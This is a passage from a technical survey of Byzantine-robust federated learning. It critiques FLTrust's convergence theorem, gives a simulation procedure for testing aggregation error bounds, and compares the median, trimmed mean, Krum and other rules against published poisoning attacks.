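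The appendix also requires Δ₁ to be at most σ₁²/γ₁, with a similar limit on Δ₂, but the theorem omits this condition. If σ₁ = γ₁ and δ = 1%, the limit on Δ₁ alone requires 370 clean points for 100 parameters and about 360,000 for 100,000 parameters, whereas most of the experiments use 100 clean points.

### Why the theorem gives no convergence

The bound shrinks over time only if ρ is positive, which means

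√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24ηΔ₂ + 2ηL < 1

The square root comes from a lemma in the appendix that sets the step size to η = μ/(2L²). With this step size, 2ηL equals μ/L. Write r for μ/L, which is never above 1. Even with unlimited clean data, so that Δ₂ = 0, the condition becomes

√(1 − r²/4) + r < 1

Moving r to the other side and squaring turns this into r > 1.6, which is impossible. The original left side is about 1.10 at r = 0.1 and about 1.87 at r = 1. So ρ is always negative, and the first term of the bound grows in every round. The printed inequality already fails at t = 0, before training starts, because its second term is negative.

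Changing the step size η does not help. The lemma's proof shows, before fixing η, that an exact gradient step multiplies the distance from w* by at most √(1 − ημ + η²L²). Adding 2ηL gives a sum below 1 only if ηL is both below 1/2 and above (4 − r)/3, which is impossible because (4 − r)/3 is at least 1. A better analysis of the exact step would not help either. In general, the bound on that factor cannot be lower than 1 − ημ, and adding 2ηL brings the sum above 1 because 2ηL is larger than ημ.

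The problem originates in an earlier lemma, which bounds the gradient error by

‖g − ∇F(w)‖ ≤ 3·‖g₀ − ∇F(w)‖ + 2·‖∇F(w)‖

This inequality is correct, but its last term allows the aggregated gradient to equal −∇F(w), which would move the model in the wrong direction. The rule does not allow this when g₀ is accurate. Every gradient with a positive score has the same length as g₀ and lies less than 90 degrees from it, so the distance between g and g₀ is less than √2·‖g₀‖. That replaces the factor 2 with √2, which is still too large because a vector perpendicular to the population gradient and equally long has this error, and following it makes no progress.

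If all clients are malicious, they can make the aggregate almost orthogonal to the server's gradient. Suppose F(w) = ‖w‖²/2, the server has unlimited clean data, and every client sends the same vector, which has the same norm as the server's gradient and a cosine of 0.01 with it. The scores are tiny, but dividing by their sum gives the vector full weight. With η = 1/2, the model's distance from the optimum grows by about 11% per round. For any fixed step size, the attackers can choose a cosine small enough to make the distance grow. A convergence theorem for this rule therefore cannot cover every number of malicious clients unless it depends on the malicious fraction α.

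### A guarantee that depends on α

In an idealised case, it is easy to calculate how much honest clients help. Suppose the clean data and each honest client's data are unlimited, so all their gradients equal ∇F(w). If all malicious clients have cosine c, the part of g that points along ∇F(w), as a share of the correct length, is

( (1 − α) + αc² )/( (1 − α) + αc )

The most harmful c makes this share equal to

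a = 2√(1 − α)/(1 + √(1 − α))

Because F is smooth and g is never longer than ∇F(w), the loss falls in every round where the gradient is not zero, as long as η is below 2a/L.

| Malicious fraction | Share a | Step size must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.66/L |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.96/L |
| 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.36/L |
| 1 | 0 | no step size works |

So FLTrust's rule can tolerate a large malicious majority, but the safe step size shrinks as the honest minority does.

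With little clean data, the calculation fails near the optimum. *ByGARS* also notes that correct gradients are likely to form a small angle with the server's only while the model is far from the optimum. In the example with 100 parameters and 1,000 points per client, suppose the server has 100 clean points. Once the population gradient's length falls to 0.1, the noise in the server's gradient is about ten times as long. The cosine between an honest client's gradient and the server's then averages 0.03 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so more than a third of honest clients get a trust score of zero.

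The published bound would in any case be weaker than what the server could achieve without the clients. By the appendix's lemma, the clean-data gradient is at most 8Δ₂·‖w − w*‖ + 4Δ₁ from the population gradient. The bound for gradient descent on the clean data alone would then have 8ηΔ₂ in place of 24ηΔ₂ and no 2ηL term, so this method does converge to a neighbourhood of the best model if there is enough data.

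In practice, the clients' updates improve accuracy a great deal. On handwritten digits with moderately heterogeneous clients, Cao and colleagues measured an error rate of 21% when training on the 100 clean images alone and 5% with FLTrust. Under an attack designed against it, FLTrust stayed about as accurate as plain averaging without an attack until roughly 40% to 60% of clients were malicious, depending on the data set.

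These results depend on representative clean data. When 40% of the clean digit images came from one class instead of the usual 10%, the error rate under attack was at most 8%. When 80% came from one class, the attack designed against FLTrust raised the error rate to 90%, which is no better than guessing.

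## Testing a bound on simulated attacks

In a simulation, the tester can measure the error that a bound limits, because the tester chooses the data distribution and can calculate the population gradient exactly. For real data, the population gradient is unknown, so this error can't be measured. A simulation can show that a bound is wrong or far too large, or that the error depends on α, n, m or d differently than the theory predicts. It cannot prove a bound, because it tries only some of the possible attacks.

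### A simulation with a known gradient

The linear regression problem from the section on noise suits this purpose. Its features are +1 or −1, its label noise is normal, and its population gradient is w − w*.

1. Choose w*, a model w, and values for m, n, d and α. Draw n data points for each client and compute all m gradients.
2. Pick αm clients at random and replace their gradients with the attacker's vectors.
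3. Apply the aggregation rule and record the difference between its output and w − w*. Also record the error of the plain average of the honest gradients, as a baseline.
4. Repeat with new data but the same direction of attack. If the error stays below the bound in 300 runs, the bound's failure probability under this attack is below 1%, with 95% confidence.
5. Average the recorded difference vectors over all runs. The length of the result is the systematic shift, and the variation around it is sampling error.
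6. Change α, n, m or d, one at a time, and plot the error with both axes logarithmic. The slope is the exponent in the rate.

*ByzFL* (2025) describes an open library with many of the rules and standard attacks, which saves most of the programming.

The table shows what the tester should find for the coordinate-wise median at the true model. The label noise has variance 1, and the malicious clients send huge values in every coordinate. The starting point is m = 100, n = 1,000, d = 100 and α = 0.1.

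| Change | Systematic shift | Sampling error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.061 |
| n = 4,000 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| m = 400 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| m = 10,000 | 0.044 | 0.004 | 0.044 |
| d = 400 | 0.088 | 0.084 | 0.122 |
| α = 0.05 | 0.021 | 0.041 | 0.046 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.101 | 0.045 | 0.110 |

Quadrupling n halves the error, which is a slope of −1/2 on a log-log plot. Adding clients at the same malicious fraction reduces the error at first, but never below 0.044. Quadrupling d doubles the error because the attacker shifts every coordinate.

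Between α = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the systematic shift roughly doubles, as the theory predicts, but the total error rises only by a factor of 1.33, which could be mistaken for growth in proportion to √α. A tester should therefore fit the slope to the shift rather than the total error. At larger fractions the shift grows faster than α. At α = 0.4 it is 0.31, seven times as large as at α = 0.1.

With skewed noise and little data per client, the median's error should fall faster than 1/√n, because its bias falls as 1/n.

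These runs test the bound at only one model. To test a bound that covers all models, the tester can run the whole training on fixed data, let the malicious clients see that data, and record the error in every round. The largest recorded error is a lower limit on the error at the worst model.

### How loose the constants are

The regression problem with a single parameter allows an exact comparison with the theorem of Yin and colleagues, because the noise is normal and has the same variance at every model. For 10,000 clients with 1,000 points each, α = 0.1 and a parameter space of diameter 1, their published bound for the median is 0.020. This is 4.6 times the error of 0.0044 that the huge-value attack causes. The ratio would still be about 2.6 with unlimited clients and data.

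More parameters make the bounds looser. For ten parameters and 3,500 clients, the bounds that cover all models were 0.13 for the median and 0.98 for the trimmed mean. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, the same attack causes errors of about 0.014 and 0.021 at one model, so the bounds are about 9 and 46 times as large as the errors. The bounds may be less loose than these factors suggest, since the error could be larger at some other model. In the example with 100 parameters, Krum's bound of 6.6 was about 26 times the error from the subtle attack described there.

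A simulation can therefore confirm the exponents in a rate even when the bound's numerical value is useless. A server operator who needs a realistic error estimate can get one from the simulation, but a cleverer attack might cause a larger error.

### Attacks that stay within the honest spread

Sending huge values is the most harmful attack on the median and the trimmed mean in any one coordinate, but a server can recognise them. The next table shows how much damage less conspicuous values do. It assumes normal noise, many clients and α = β = 0.1, and all numbers are in standard deviations of an honest client's gradient.

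| Distance of malicious values from the mean | Shift of plain mean | Shift of trimmed mean | Shift of median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

About 16% of honest clients send values more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a malicious value at that distance does not stand out. It still shifts the median as far as an extreme value would, and the trimmed mean about 60% as far. The malicious term in the bounds therefore describes a realistic case.

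*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) made this point. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the attack in that paper showed that small, coordinated changes by a few clients can undermine training under Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, which combines the two. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang and colleagues, 2020) tailored the malicious vectors to the server's aggregation rule. Both results are consistent with the bounds, which allow for any malicious vector. The attacks show that a shift within the bounds can be enough to spoil a model, especially late in training. Once the population gradient is shorter than Δ, the aggregated gradient may point in the wrong direction.

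Evidence on the gradient error itself comes mainly from mean estimation, where the true mean is known. The standard test in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* uses 500 vectors in 500 dimensions, with 10% of the vectors corrupted. One attack puts the corrupted vectors in a tight cluster, about as far from the true mean as honest vectors are. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median were considerably less accurate than spectral filters, even with a lot of data, and seemed to do worse than the plain mean at high corruption levels. This can happen because, as the table above shows, the plain mean shifts the least when the corrupted vectors are one standard deviation away in each coordinate.

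The best filters were nearly as accurate as the average of the honest vectors. On a simple corrupted data set, one filter had an error of 1.07, while the average of about 450 honest vectors would have an error of √(500/450) ≈ 1.05. The plain average of all the vectors had an error of 2.47.

The study also tested an attacker who removes the honest vectors that are most extreme in one direction instead of adding false ones. No method beat the plain average, and in most settings none matched the average of the original data. This fits the lower-bound argument, in which the server cannot detect that an upper tail is missing.

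### How a test can hide a failure

A weak attack makes every rule look robust. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found an extreme case when he tested eight rules on medical data from four or six hospitals. With one attacker, the standard formula for Baruch and colleagues' attack gives a perturbation of zero, so the attacker sends the average of all the updates. Malkani excluded these runs. Including them in a benchmark would wrongly count them as successful defences.

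The ranking of attacks also depends on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on clients that held different data and sent gradients, and averaged the accuracy over many defences. On handwritten digits, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered accuracy from 93.7% to 31.6%, and that of Fang and colleagues lowered it to 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, Baruch and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy from 63.0% to only 57.7%, while Fang and colleagues' attack lowered it to 29.1%. A test should therefore include several attacks. It should report the worst result for each rule, because the bounds also concern the worst case.

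Tuning on runs without an attack favours settings that offer no protection. In Chen, Zhang and Huang's CIFAR-10 experiments, the trimmed mean was most accurate in such runs when it trimmed nothing, but that setting failed completely under attack. Tuning the threshold for clipping or for the Huber loss has the same problem, because a very large threshold turns the rule into the plain average.

Tests with few dimensions can miss failures in large models. In the mean estimation study, a filter with its original threshold had an error of 13.49, more than five times that of the plain average. The threshold was designed for cases with far more vectors than dimensions. Adding a sampling-noise term that depends on √(d/m) reduced the error to the 1.07 given above.

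The order of the clients can also matter. The same study divided the 500 vectors into ten groups and took the median of the group averages, which worked almost as well as the filters. This would be hard to explain if the groups were random, because each would contain about five corrupted vectors and its average would shift as far as the overall average. The corrupted vectors may have been listed together and filled a single group. A tester should shuffle the clients before forming batches.

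### Why accuracy does not test the bound

Yin and colleagues' 2018 experiments with wrong labels are an early example of a test by accuracy. The team randomly split 60,000 images of handwritten digits among the clients and set the trimming fraction β to the true fraction of malicious clients.

| | Logistic regression | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 40 | 10 |
| Malicious clients | 2 (5%) | 1 (10%) |
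| Plain mean, no attack | 88.0% | 94.3% |
| Plain mean | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| Median | 87.2% | 87.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.9% | 90.7% |

The results show that both rules help against this attack, but they barely test the error bound. Each column uses a single value of α, n, m and d, so it cannot show how the error changes with any of them. Wrong labels are also a mild attack. The median's theorem does not apply here because the logistic model, with 784 pixels and ten classes, has at least 7,840 parameters, for which the theorem would require more than 400,000 clients.

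Accuracy is also a poor substitute for the gradient error. Multiplying every weight of a logistic model by ten leaves its predicted classes unchanged, but may move the model far from the best one. Conversely, a small error can change many predictions if the scores of two classes are close. Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 87% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which equals the difference between the median and the trimmed mean in the first column.

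A client that attacks also stops contributing honest data, and that absence alone can reduce accuracy. Malkani separated this effect from that of the malicious vectors by repeating the training without the attacking hospital, with the remaining hospitals using the same minibatches. In one task, a linear model on top of a fixed image network classified skin lesions. When the largest of six hospitals attacked, accuracy under median aggregation fell by 7.5 percentage points because that hospital's data were missing and by only 3.8 because of the attack. Without this control, the whole loss would have looked like a failure of the median.

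Average accuracy can also hide damage to individual clients. Malkani also trained a logistic model to predict heart disease at four hospitals. Of all the attacks he tried, a mild one within the honest spread had the smallest effect on average accuracy, but under the median it lowered accuracy at the worst-served honest hospital by 9.5 points. Under plain averaging, that hospital's accuracy barely changed.

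### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, using LeNet-5 (a small convolutional network) on handwritten digits and the larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy when clients send gradients, averaged over the attacks that manipulate those gradients. DnC is a spectral filter that works on a random subset of coordinates, and FLTrust uses clean data held by the server.

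| Rule | Digits, same distribution | Digits, different distributions | CIFAR-10, same distribution | CIFAR-10, different distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 71.2 | 47.0 | 57.4 | 51.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6 | 39.8 | 62.6 | 56.1 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 71.4 | 61.0 |
| Geometric median | 66.2 | 45.3 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Krum | 70.4 | 45.5 | 65.8 | 43.9 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 75.2 | 52.3 |
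| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 75.4 | 69.3 |

The median beat the plain mean in all four columns, but the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum each did worse than the plain mean in at least one. Every rule did worse when clients had different data, which is consistent with the heterogeneity term in the bounds. Part of this drop would occur without an attack, especially on CIFAR-10.

With only a few clients, one attacker is a large fraction of them. In Malkani's experiments on skin lesions, with one malicious hospital out of six, plain averaging lost 9.4 points, averaged over attacks and attackers, and the robust rules lost 2.2 to 5.5. On the heart data, with one out of four, plain averaging lost 6.6 points and the robust rules without size weights lost 6.0 to 8.4, so these rules gave little or no protection.

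Weighting clients by their amount of data can give malicious clients more than half of the total weight. The largest skin-lesion centre held 53.4% of the training data, so a weighted median returned that centre's update. When that centre attacked, the weighted median lost 25.1 points to the attack itself, compared with 3.8 for the unweighted median. For a weighted rule, α should therefore be the malicious clients' share of the total weight.

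*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) includes a test in which the server was set for too few attackers. With two coordinated attackers among six clients, the trimmed mean had a prediction error of 84.0 and the median 37.3. Dropping two values at each end would have made the trimmed mean equal to the median, so it must have dropped fewer values at each end than there were attackers, and its guarantee did not apply. Krum recovered from the coordinated attack although it was set for a single attacker, but this does not guarantee that it would recover from other attacks.

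Other tests varied the malicious fraction α. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) used 25 clients and six kinds of attack at the same time. Every robust rule did worse with 12 malicious clients than with six, as predicted, but two values of α are too few to tell whether the error grows as α or √α.

*Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) reports accuracy on handwritten digits for the geometric median and plain averaging. With 20% to 30% malicious clients, both stayed above 98%. At 40%, accuracy was about 88% for the geometric median and 93% for plain averaging, and at 50% the geometric median fell to about 71%. The predicted gradient error grows steadily between 20% and 30%, but accuracy hardly changed over that range and dropped sharply only afterward. This drop is compatible with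 bounds that grow rapidly near one half, but confirming how fast they grow would require measuring the distance to a known gradient.
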